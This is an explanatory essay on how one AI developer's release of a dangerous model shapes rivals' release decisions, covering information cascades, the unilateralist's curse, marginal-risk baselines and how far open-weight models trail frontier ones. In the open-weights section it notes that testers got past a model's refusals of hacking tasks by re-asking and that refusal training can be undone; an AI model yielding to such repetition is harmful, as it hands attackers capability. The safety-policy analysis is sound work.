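# How one AI developer's first move changes what other developers do

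## What changes for other developers when one acts first

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) repeatedly have to decide whether to take a step that could do serious harm, such as releasing a more capable model, publishing a model for anyone to copy, or training a much larger successor. A handful of companies work on similar systems at the same time, and each can see what the others release. When one takes a step that the rest had held back from, the rest have to decide again with more information. Some may take the rival's decision as evidence that the step was safe. Others may conclude that the danger now exists whatever they do, so holding back achieves little. Both lines of reasoning can lead to another release, and both can be wrong.

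Suppose five companies have each trained a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. Each has run its own tests, the results are mixed, and all five keep their models private. Then one company, the first mover, releases its model to the public. The other four, the followers, now face the same choice after seeing another company make it. Their own models are as dangerous as before. Each follower still has its private signal, which is what it has learned from its own tests about the safety of releasing its model and which its rivals cannot see. But it can now guess at the first mover's private signal, and if it releases its own model, a similar one will already be public.

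Developers reach different conclusions about similar risks. In August 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, slowed the release of its upcoming model Astra because of its potentially critical hacking abilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic said that month that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as refusing dangerous requests, filtering, limiting who gets access and protecting the model's files against theft. Anthropic was also using a stronger model internally and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Each company could read the other's conclusions, but much of the evidence behind them came from models that outsiders did not have.

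### What followers can learn

A release proves that the step is technically possible. This matters most to developers who are behind. A team that doubts a method works will put little money into it, and a rival's working product removes that doubt. The four followers in the example already have such models, so they learn nothing on this point.

Followers also learn whether customers want the product. That takes longer, because they have to watch sign-ups, prices and revenue over weeks or months. A launch that draws few buyers weakens the case for following.

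Followers may infer that the step is safe from the first mover's decision to go ahead, since it had its own tests and presumably looked at them, and from whether an incident follows. The decision is weak evidence if the first mover tested carelessly or cared mainly about sales. A month without an incident also shows little if the feared harm takes a year to prepare. If one developer after another trusts earlier releases over its own tests, the result is an information cascade, a long run of identical choices that rests on very few private signals.

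The remaining lesson is that the risk may now exist whatever the follower does. This leads to the "already out there" argument, that a release adds little or no risk because a similar capability is already available. A company can make this argument without changing its mind about the danger. It can believe that the first mover made a serious mistake and still reason that anyone who wants such a tool now has one.

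Developers that follow a first mover can easily give two reasons, that the step looks safe and that the capability is already available anyway. If criminals then use the first mover's model to break into a hospital's network, a follower that released because it thought the step was safe has lost its reason and ought to reconsider. The attack doesn't weaken the second reason, since it only confirms that criminals already had the capability.

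### Competitive pressure

A follower can also act without learning anything. Firms in every industry copy one another, and *Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts the many theories of why they do into two groups. In information-based theories, firms follow others that they believe know more than they do. In rivalry-based theories, firms copy to keep level with competitors or to soften the rivalry. Lessons about feasibility, demand and safety fit the information-based group. The "already out there" argument fits neither group well, because a follower that uses it is not deferring to the first mover's judgment and need not be worried about losing sales to it.

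Caution takes money and time. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), a careful company may also lose the advantages of being first, such as an early claim on scarce resources. However, the paper acknowledges that these advantages may be weak in AI, and that latecomers to a market often do better than pioneers. Where being first matters less, companies gain less from speed and have less reason to cut corners.

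Competitive pressure can lead a developer to act even when a rival's first move gives it no reassurance. In early 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude models and labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused some military uses on safety grounds. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, as Axios recounted in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Anthropic's refusal was, if anything, a reason for caution, and OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but a large customer now needed a supplier. Fortune (2026) reported a broader claim from Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

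A little arithmetic keeps these influences apart. Suppose that a developer releases a model when

s × G + L > p × H

Here s is the chance that the product works, G is the gain from selling it if it does, and L is the loss from leaving the market to a rival. On the other side, p is the probability that the step is dangerous, and H is the harm the developer's own release would add if the step is dangerous. Proof that the step is possible raises s, and evidence of demand raises G. Inferring that the step is safe lowers p, and the "already out there" argument lowers H. Competitive pressure raises L.

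Suppose a developer is sure its product works (s = 1), with G = 10, L = 0, p = 0.2 and H = 100. The expected harm of 20 exceeds the gain of 10, so it holds back. Then a rival releases. If the developer cuts its estimate of p to 0.08, expected harm falls to 8 and it releases. If it keeps p at 0.2 but decides that its own model would add only 40 units of harm, expected harm also falls to 8 and it releases. If it changes neither estimate but now stands to lose 12 by waiting, the left side rises to 22, above the expected harm of 20, and it releases. Outsiders see the same release in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, they need evidence of what the developer knew, what reasons it gave, and what it did when the news changed.

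### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explained why someone may well move first by mistake even if nobody is greedy. When well-meaning actors can each take a harmful step alone, the chance that at least one misjudges it and acts rises with their number. In their model, N agents each want to act only if the step is good for everyone, but each sees the step's true value plus an independent random error. An agent acts if its estimate is positive, so the most optimistic estimate determines whether the step is taken. If the true value is negative and each agent has a chance q of seeing it as positive, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − q)^N. For example, if the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts wrongly about 16%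 of the time. The chance of a wrongful act rises to about 50% with four agents and about 82% with ten.

AI developers only partly fit this model. They earn money from releases, which makes a mistaken step more likely than the formula implies. They also use similar tests and read the same research, so their errors overlap, which makes a mistaken step less likely. Bostrom and his colleagues propose that each agent hold back more than its own estimate would suggest. In one version of the model, where good and bad steps are equally common, each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1.

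The 2016 paper's model covers only the first act. Its agents judge the value of a step independently, without watching one another. That value is the same whoever takes the step, and the outcome depends only on whether at least one agent goes ahead. These assumptions fit the publication of a secret. Once the *Progressive* magazine had printed the workings of the hydrogen bomb, a second magazine could hardly have made much difference by printing them too. But developers release AI models one after another, and those who held back have to choose again after the first release. The paper does not address whether they should then revise their estimates, or whether their own releases would add further harm.

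One of the paper's examples comes close to these questions. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could set off a chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought German scientists were probably working on a bomb. He told colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He was acting like a follower, but he had only guessed that there was a first mover, and he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

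Later writers have stretched the term. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to developers who race because they think their rivals' safety measures are worse than their own. That motive matches the fear Marks described, but the mechanism differs from the one in the 2016 model. In that model it makes no difference who acts, whereas these developers race because they think it does. The formula for N agents therefore can't be used to calculate how much danger such a race adds.

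### Risk compared with what?

Whether a follower's release makes things worse depends on what it is compared with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes absolute risk, the total risk of harm from all sources, from marginal risk, the difference a model makes relative to a baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1% without AI, 4% once the first mover's model is public, and 4.5% once a follower's model is public too. Absolute risk is then 4.5%. The two models together have added 3.5 percentage points relative to a world without AI, and the follower's model has added half a point relative to a baseline that already includes the first mover's.

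Williams and colleagues also list human performance, the models available at some earlier date, and the company's own previous model as possible baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a world without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which one they mean. The choice of baseline largely determines how much a first move can matter. A rival's release doesn't change a developer's assessment if the developer always compares its model with the technology of 2023. But if it compares its model with the riskiest one on the market, a rival's reckless release makes its own model look safer, even as absolute risk goes up. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that absolute risk can rise undetected when baselines shift.

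Developers publish safety frameworks, usually written as conditional rules, that specify which capabilities require which safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes one threshold for identifying abilities that could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards, and another for determining whether a model with those abilities is safe enough to deploy or train further once the safeguards are in place. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with such a framework in October 2025.

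### Closed leaders and open followers

The number of developers at the frontier is small. A critic of marginal-risk reasoning, writing on the forum LessWrong in *marginal risk is bs*, put it at three to ten, depending on how one counts. The leaders mostly keep their models closed, so customers reach them only through the company's own services. Close behind come models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. (Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training.)

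A follower who says that a risk is there to stay has a stronger case if the first mover released its model openly. The first mover can still withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards. A company can also open a closed model later, but nobody can close an open one, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI. An open release also removes most safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, filters and user bans all depend on control over access, and that people who hold the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse. The open model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks in AISI's tests, but the testers got past this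 by asking again.

Several groups have measured how far open models trail frontier models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its estimates, which use one index of general capability and another of hacking skills. AISI ran its own hacking tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the most recent figures, which count the days that open models took to match scores frontier models had reached earlier.

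| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag of leading open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

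The rows come from different tests, so they do not form a single trend. Within AISI's own work, the lag on hacking was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and then shrank. The lag also depends on which model is compared. Raschka put another open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind on the same date. These figures cannot include models that nobody outside the company has measured, like the one Anthropic kept for internal use.

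AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar abilities circulate without safeguards. The measurements don't show how long a closed developer's restraint could make a difference, because they record how quickly open models caught up after the leaders had released. If the leaders had held back, open developers would have had no working product to learn from, and nobody has measured how long they would have taken without one.

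## What a rival's release says about safety

A developer that has held back may conclude from a rival's release that the rival's tests came out well. How far the release should change its mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the rival's release is if releasing is safe than if it is dangerous. The developer multiplies its odds of safety by this ratio. A ratio of 3 turns even odds into odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% probability of safety, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

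Suppose a step is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each developer's private tests are right 70% of the time. A rival that follows only its own tests will release 70% of the time if the step is safe and 30% of the time if it is dangerous. A release is therefore 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as likely if the step is safe, which raises the probability of safety from 50% to 70%. For a follower whose own tests pointed to danger, the release raises that probability from 30% to 50%, because the two sets of results cancel out.

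That can be enough to change a decision. The developer in the earlier example would gain 10 by releasing, would add 100 units of harm if the step is dangerous, and puts the chance of danger at 20%. It will release once that estimate falls below 10%, and one release by a rival that follows its tests lowers it to 9.7%.

This assumes that the two companies' models are either both safe or both dangerous. But the follower's model has its own abilities and safeguards, which the rival hasn't tested. If there is an 80% chance that the models are alike, and the rival's results are irrelevant if they aren't, the release raises the probability that the follower's model is safe to 66% instead of 70%. The standard models of copying ignore such differences between AI models, so they somewhat overstate what followers learn.

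### Why the third developer ignores its own tests

The theory of information cascades dates from two papers published in 1992. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrated it with 100 people choosing between neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each person also has a private tip. All the tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B. But the one person with a tip for A arrives first and chooses A. The second person can tell that the first had a tip for A. That tip cancels her own tip for B, so she goes by the 51% and picks A as well. She would have picked A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was in. The same is true of everyone after that, so all 100 people eat at A.

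Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, analysed a version with two equally likely states, which fits the choice between releasing and holding back. Developers decide one at a time in a fixed order. Each sees what the earlier ones did but not their test results. Each releases if it thinks the step is more likely safe than dangerous, and tosses a coin if the two seem equally likely.

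Suppose the first three developers to decide, A, B and C, each have tests that are right 70% of the time. A has only its own tests to go on, so it follows them. B can work out A's result from A's decision. If A released and B's tests also look good, B releases. If A released but B's tests indicate danger, the two results cancel out and B tosses a coin.

Suppose A and B have both released. If the step is safe, the chance that both would release is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 59.5%. If it is dangerous, the chance is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 19.5%. The likelihood ratio is about 3.05, which puts the probability of safety at 75% before C looks at its own results. Good results would raise it to 88%, and bad results would lower it to 57%, which is still more than half. C therefore releases whatever its tests found.

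The next developer knows this, so it learns nothing from C's release and faces the same choice C did. It releases too, and so does every developer after it. The probability of safety stays at 75% however many of them release.

If A and B both hold back, the same reasoning works in reverse and nobody releases. If one releases and the other holds back, their decisions cancel and C starts afresh, as A did. When the step is dangerous, the first two developers start a run of releases 19.5% of the time and a run of refusals 59.5% of the time. In the remaining 21% of cases, their decisions cancel. Since cancelling only restarts the process, the chance that it ends with every later developer releasing is 19.5/(19.5 + 59.5), or about 25%.

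Adding developers doesn't help, because a cascade has begun about 96% of the time by the time four have decided, and the test results of all later developers then go unused. A lone developer that trusts its own tests is wrong 30% of the time, and watching others removes only about a sixth of those errors. If nine developers pooled their results and took a majority vote, they would be wrong about 10% of the time, and with 25 developers the error would fall below 2%. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of three decades of this research, that people in this model who see only one another's actions never get more than half the improvement that sharing their private signals would bring.

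A slightly better-informed leader makes things worse. If A's tests are right 71% of the time and everyone else's are right 70% of the time, B and every later developer should copy A even when their own results differ. The whole industry then relies on one set of tests and is wrong 29% of the time. Followers would do better than in a field of equals only if the leader's accuracy exceeded 75%. Some institutions avoid this problem by having members vote in reverse order of seniority. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives the example of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court. In AI, however, the developers with the most capable models, and often the most experience of testing them, tend to go first.

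The cost of testing has a similar effect. In the same survey's version with costly signals, only A pays for tests, however cheap they are. Once A has released, even the worst test result would only bring B back to even odds, where releasing is as good as holding back. Testing can't improve B's decision, so B doesn't pay for it, and neither does any developer after B. If the step is dangerous, there is then a 30% chance that every developer releases. Developers have other reasons to test, including the promises in their safety frameworks, so the prediction that only A tests is too strong. But thorough testing is expensive, and a company that has already decided to follow has little reason to pay for it.

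Two of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. It sets the threshold for release at a 50% probability of safety, which is low for a step that could do serious harm. If a developer insisted on 80%, its decision after two releases would still depend on its own tests, since bad results would leave the probability at 57% and good results would raise it to 88%. The model also leaves out competition. In 1992, when Bikhchandani and colleagues looked for real cascades, they preferred cases without penalties or rewards for acting alike, because those incentives produce uniform behaviour by themselves. AI developers lose customers by holding back, so a series of similar releases is not enough to show that a cascade took place.

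### The most optimistic developer goes first

Several AI developers test at about the same time, and the one with the most favourable results is the likeliest to release. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and pay too much. The winner's error grows with the number of bidders. If estimates are right on average and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of five estimates will on average be about 1.2 too high, and the highest of ten about 1.5 too high.

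A follower has to allow for this when it interprets a release. Suppose n developers test independently and each acts on its own result, and the follower knows only that at least one released. The chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.3^n if the step is safe and 1 − 0.7^n if it is dangerous.

| Developers that tested | Chance of at least one release if safe | Chance of at least one release if dangerous | Probability of safety after a release |
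|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 51% | 64.1% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 83.2% | 54.5% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 97.2% | 50.7% |

With ten developers, someone will almost certainly release whether or not the step is safe, so a release by someone is almost no evidence of safety. A follower that chose one rival in advance and then saw that rival release could still raise its estimated probability of safety to 70%. It would be wrong to make the same update after watching the whole field and waiting for any developer to release.

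This determines whether the developer that puts the danger at 20% and needs it below 10% should release. If it knows only that at least one of its four rivals released, its estimate falls to 16%, and it should keep waiting.

A follower often knows more than that. Suppose that exactly one of five developers released, and that the other four tested and declined. The one favourable set of results cancels one of the four unfavourable sets, leaving three, so the likelihood ratio is (0.3/0.7)^3, or about 0.08. The probability of safety falls from 50% to about 7%. If the follower is one of the four, this figure already includes its own tests. It should be more worried after the release than when it knew only its own results, because it has learned that three other developers saw the same warning signs.

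### What silence means

The drop to 7% depends on knowing that the other four considered the step and refused it. Developers announce releases, but they seldom announce that they have finished a model, tested it and decided to keep it private. A silent rival may have refused, or it may not have a comparable model yet, in which case its silence is no evidence about safety.

Suppose that exactly one of five developers has released. Each of the other four was ready to release with some probability that doesn't depend on whether releasing is safe, and those that were ready used their test results to decide whether to release.

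| Chance that each silent developer was ready | Probability of safety |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 75% | 25% |
| 100% | 7% |

The same release is reassuring in the top row and alarming in the bottom one, so a follower needs to estimate how many rivals could have released the same thing earlier before drawing any conclusion from a first move. The situation is closer to the top row if the company is far ahead of the rest, and closer to the bottom row if several companies have had the same thing for months.

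Herrera and Hörner (2012), in *Biased Social Learning*, built this uncertainty into a cascade model. People get the chance to invest at random times, and others see those who invest but not those who decline. The longer nobody invests, the more likely it is that someone had the chance and declined, so confidence in the investment falls gradually, then jumps when somebody invests. In one of their examples, confidence starts at 50% and falls to about 30% after a quiet period in which about five people would normally have had the chance. A first investment then raises it only to about 52%, because the quiet period offsets nearly all of the good news. A good opportunity may also go unused forever, because everyone who finds it assumes that others have already rejected it.

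This model works because people know roughly how often chances arise. Without that knowledge, they can't treat a lack of adoptions as a warning. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which people see only the total number of adopters and don't know how many others chose before them. Cascades can then form around adoption but not around refusal. A developer that hears about every release but never about a decision not to release is in much the same situation.

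A developer that stays silent may also have good results but be waiting for someone else to go first. Even when a decision not to release a model becomes public, the reasons may stay private. When rivals heard that Anthropic was keeping its stronger model for internal use, they could not tell whether the reason was test results, costs or a lack of computing power.

### First movers with a lower bar

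Suppose instead that the first mover doesn't always follow its tests. It needs revenue so badly that it releases every time the results look good and half the time when they look bad. It then releases 85% of the time if the step is safe and 65% of the time if it is dangerous, so its release raises the probability of safety from 50% to only 57%. If it releases 80% of the time despite bad results, the probability rises to only 52%. A release is no evidence of safety if the developer would have released whatever the results, or never tested at all.

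Doubt about whether the first mover tested at all also weakens the evidence. If there is an even chance that it skipped its tests and would have released anyway, the probability that the step is safe is again 57%. A release by an unusually careful company is stronger evidence. If a company releases only after two independent rounds of tests have both gone well, it will release 49% of the time if the step is safe and 9% of the time if it is dangerous, so its release puts the probability of safety at 84%.

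Other developers can partly judge how strict a rival's standard for release is from its record, its published test results and its finances. They may still give the release too much weight. In two experiments, Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2023), in *Heterogeneous Tastes and Social (Mis)Learning*, found that people infer too much from others' actions when those actions reveal little about the facts, and too little when they reveal a lot.

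Of five developers, the first to release is likely to have the best safety results, the lowest bar for release, or both. Competition lowers that bar further. The firms that followers most often see move first are therefore also the ones whose releases should count least as evidence of safety.

### Months without an accident

After a release, followers can also watch what happens. If nothing goes wrong for several months, they may conclude that the first mover was right. How much they should learn from those months depends on how likely a visible accident would have been if the model were dangerous.

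Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A dangerous model has probability a of causing an accident that outsiders notice during the period, and a safe model never causes one. If no such accident occurs, the probability that the model is safe rises from 50% to 1/(2 − a). This is only about 53% if a is 10%, but 67% if a is 50% and 91% if a is 90%. A period without noticed accidents is therefore good evidence against frequent, obvious failures, such as a chatbot insulting customers, but poor evidence against rare catastrophes.

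A model with a 10% chance of causing a visible accident can still be quite likely to do harm. Suppose there is a 40% chance that criminals use it in a serious attack within six months, a 50% chance that the victim discovers the attack, and a 50% chance that investigators then trace it to the model. The chance of a visible accident is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%.

Evidence from quiet periods accumulates if each carries the same independent risk. Four in a row at 10% each would raise the probability of safety to about 60%, and ten would raise it to about 74%. But ten companies' models running side by side for six months don't count as ten independent trials. They have many of the same users, and if investigators fail to trace an attack to one model, they will probably fail to trace it to another. A quiet period also does little to offset strong contrary evidence. If four of five developers tested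 and declined, six quiet months at 10% raise the probability of safety from about 7% to 8%.

An accident after a rival's release is much stronger evidence about safety than a period without one. If safe models never cause such accidents, a single accident shows that the rival's model is unsafe. Followers therefore gain confidence slowly and can lose it in a day, but only after someone has been harmed.

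Even full knowledge of outcomes may not correct a mistake. Bikhchandani and colleagues recount in the 2021 survey a case studied by Cao, Han and Hirshleifer, where everyone sees the result of every earlier choice. If the first option tried turns out to be acceptable, people can settle on it for good and never find out that the other was better. If AI developers all wrongly hold back, there are no results to show them their mistake. Developers that all release in the same way also never learn whether a slower or more limited release would have done better. The survey also cites a finding by Le, Subramanian and Berry that more accurate reviews from earlier customers can make a wrong cascade more likely, because people stop using their own information sooner.

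### Developers that allow for selection

A rational developer could foresee that the most optimistic developer tends to act, and could hold back more to compensate. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that informal accounts of the unilateralist's curse leave this out. The curse applies to actors that rely naively on their own judgment. The post applies the mathematics of a 1998 paper by Feddersen and Pesendorfer to actors who share the same goals and decide at the same time, without seeing one another's choices.

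Since one release is enough, a developer's decision matters only if no other developer releases. It should therefore decide based on what it would believe in that case. If the others follow their tests and none of them releases, all of their tests must have found danger. With five developers and tests that are right 70% of the time, a developer with good results would then put the probability of safety at about 7%, just as if it had seen the other four decline, so it should not release. But if every developer reasons this way and never releases, the lack of releases carries no information, and a developer with good results should trust its own results after all.

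The post resolves the circularity by having each actor with good results randomise, acting just often enough that acting and staying silent are equally attractive. With 15 actors, tests that are right 75% of the time and a threshold of 50%, each actor with good results should act about 15% of the time. For five developers with tests that are right 70% of the time, the same method gives about 42%. The resulting error rates are as follows.

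| How the decision is made | Dangerous step taken | Safe step missed | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers, each following its own tests | 83% | 0.2% | 42% |
| Five developers that allow for selection | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| One developer deciding alone | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Majority vote of five | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Allowing for selection removes much of the bias towards acting. As the number of developers grows, the chance that someone takes a dangerous step levels off at about 47% instead of approaching 100%. But five rational developers acting separately still do slightly worse than one developer deciding alone, and twice as badly as five that vote. The post acknowledges that its rational actors still decide poorly and recommends collaboration. Bostrom and colleagues had already noted that rational actors can manage the curse without communicating, so the disagreement is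 mostly about how often real actors are rational enough.

If first movers did correct for selection, their releases would be stronger evidence of safety. Knowing that at least one of five developers had released would raise the probability of safety to 63%, compared with 54.5% when each developer just follows its tests. A follower that can't tell whether its rivals correct for selection should estimate a probability between the two.

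There is some evidence that firms can account for the winner's curse. The post cites a study by Hendricks and colleagues that found companies bidding in US federal auctions impressively rational about it. Caution serves those bidders' own interests because they want to avoid overpaying. The argument for restraint among AI developers, by contrast, assumes that they care only about the common outcome and gain nothing from being the one to act. A developer that earns money from its own release has a reason to go ahead even if others will too. Its decision therefore matters to it whether or not others release, and the argument no longer applies.

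### Waiting for others

In the 1992 models, people must decide as soon as their turn comes. AI developers can wait, which should help because they see more of their rivals' decisions before making their own. But if every developer waits, there are no decisions for any of them to observe.

In a model by Zhang, which Bikhchandani and colleagues describe in the 2021 survey, the best-informed person moves first because people with better information have less to gain from watching others. Everyone else then follows at once, so a long quiet period ends in a sudden rush based on a single private signal. In another model, by Chamley and Gale, people put off good investments for too long because each hopes to learn from someone else's. Wang found that when people are equally well informed and patient, they may act one at a time, much as in a fixed queue. Once a cascade starts, all those left either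 invest immediately or wait for ever.

Bistritz, Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos (2019), in *Do Informational Cascades Happen with Non-myopic Agents?*, tested whether the freedom to wait prevents cascades. In their model, one randomly chosen player at each turn can buy a product of unknown quality or wait for another chance. If players lose anything by waiting, cascades become almost certain as the number of players grows, and they begin after players have revealed only a small part of what they know. If the number of players is fixed and they become more and more patient, a wrong cascade on a bad product becomes unlikely, because about half of the players reveal what they know before one can begin. Players who lose nothing by waiting avoid wrong cascades on a bad product altogether.

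Developers that fear losing customers are not patient in this sense. The result suggests that an agreement to wait would help more if it also reduced each company's losses from waiting.

### Publishing test results

Cascades are easy to break because later decisions add no information. Suppose two developers have released, starting a cascade, and an outside laboratory then publishes tests that point to danger. These tests are right 65% of the time, less often than any developer's own. They lower the likelihood ratio in favor of safety from 3.05 to about 1.64, so followers' decisions depend on their own tests again. A follower whose tests look bad now puts the probability of safety at 41% and holds back, while one whose tests look good puts it at 79% and releases. The outside tests would have the same effect after twenty releases as after two.

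Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated in 1992 how much regular publication would help. When private signals are right 75% of the time, the chance that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade is 81% with no public information. It rises to 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and to 98% with ten. This is only limited reassurance for AI, where fewer than a dozen companies may face the same choice and corrections have little time to arrive.

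Publishing early can also backfire. If a public result appears before any developer has decided, and it is slightly more reliable than each developer's own tests, they all follow it and their private results don't come out. The 1992 paper concludes that some people can be worse off after such a disclosure. Publishing after a cascade has started doesn't have this drawback, because developers' decisions have already stopped revealing their private results.

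Developers could decide before they see what others do, instead of publishing. Banerjee showed that people who don't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. If nine developers each recorded a decision privately and then revealed them together, the rest would have the equivalent of the nine-signal vote, which is wrong only 10% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing data and reasoning as a first defence, but warn that it can be slow, that people often still disagree afterwards, and that the information itself may be dangerous. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped to design a weapon would be dangerous to share.

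These results assume that followers understand how little information about safety a run of releases contains. Someone who counts five releases as five independent sets of good tests will put the odds of safety at 69 to 1, when the correct odds in the basic model are about 3 to 1. At 69 to 1, the outside laboratory's warning won't change a follower's decision, even if the follower's own tests also look bad. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues covers several models of this mistake. In some, people become ever more certain of the wrong answer, and the run gets harder to break the longer it lasts.

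### Stronger tests and more ways to release

Real test results vary in severity. A developer may find that its model gives vague help with a minor attack, or that it can break into a bank unaided. Suppose two rivals have released and a third developer gets a result that is ten times as likely if the step is dangerous as if it is safe. The odds of safety fall from about 3 to 1 to about 0.3 to 1, a probability of 23%, so the third developer holds back. Others who see it hold back after two rivals released can infer that it found something serious.

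As the survey explains, Smith and Sørensen proved that people eventually settle on the right choice if private signals can be arbitrarily strong in either direction, but may settle on the wrong one for good if signal strength is limited. The difference is smaller in practice, because learning can be so slow that nobody could tell it from a permanent mistake, and even a small cost of gathering signals brings wrong cascades back. Safety tests probably give signals of limited strength, at least when the results are reassuring. A test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous by getting it to do so, but failure to find an ability may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

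Besides releasing a model or holding it back, developers can admit a few trusted customers, add safeguards or publish a weaker version. With enough options, a company's choice reflects its test results more closely, so others can learn more from it. But adding just one option may make choices less informative. In the survey's example, each person gets a signal about whether the true value is 0 or 1, and the signal is right 70% of the time. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between their choice and the true value. If people can choose only 0 or 1, the first person follows her signal and expects to lose 0.3. If she can also choose ½, her expected loss from that choice is 0.25, so she picks it whatever her signal was, and so does everyone after her. A limited release could be such an option for AI developers. If every company would choose one whether its tests looked good or bad,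 a rival's limited release would reveal nothing about its test results.

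## Whether a second release adds risk

A follower that learns nothing about safety from a rival's release can still fall back on the "already out there" argument, which has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Anyone who wants to do harm with the capability can already get it from the first mover's model.
2. Withholding another model with the same capability would therefore prevent no harm.
3. Releasing that model would benefit customers, researchers and people who defend against attacks.
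4. Withholding it therefore gives up benefits and prevents nothing, so the developer should release it.

The argument that a second release adds little risk is strongest when the first mover's model is free, open, as capable as the follower's and has no working safeguards. Tse and colleagues accept that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. They also describe the benefits lost by withholding one. Security teams can adapt an open model and run it on their own machines when responding to an attack, and organisations with sensitive data can use one without sending that data elsewhere.

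*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes a case close to this ideal. People use open image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Many of these generators run on an ordinary laptop or phone, and nobody can recall the copies. Even if every future model had excellent safeguards, people would go on misusing the old ones. Kapoor and his colleagues therefore see little hope in stopping the generators from spreading, and more in cracking down on the pictures and on versions of the generators adapted to make them.

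Premise 2 follows from premise 1 only if harm depends on whether bad actors can get the capability at all. That is roughly true of some kinds of misuse, but not of accidents, which depend on how many people use a model, or of loss of control, since each additional model can fail in its own way.

The argument also treats releasing and withholding as the only options, but Z.AI released its open model GLM-5.3 in stages, according to Tse and colleagues. Because the model could help attackers as well as defenders, Z.AI first let selected security partners test it, then offered broader access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A follower that could do the same would give up only some of the benefits of release by waiting to publish the weights.

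### Misuse

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) examined the argument in a policy brief in October 2025. They list three conditions that must hold for a company to lower its safeguards to a rival's level without increasing the total risk of misuse. They assume the two companies' models are equally capable and don't present the list as complete.

| Condition | What must be true | Why it may not be | Verdict in the brief |
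|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Bad actors know about the rival's risky model | Its dangerous abilities may not be public | Questionable |
| Low switching costs | Bad actors can easily move to the rival's model | It may need more computing power or technical work, especially if it is open and they are used to a closed one | Questionable |
| No complementarities | Bad actors gain nothing by using both models | Models with different strengths may do more harm together | Unlikely |

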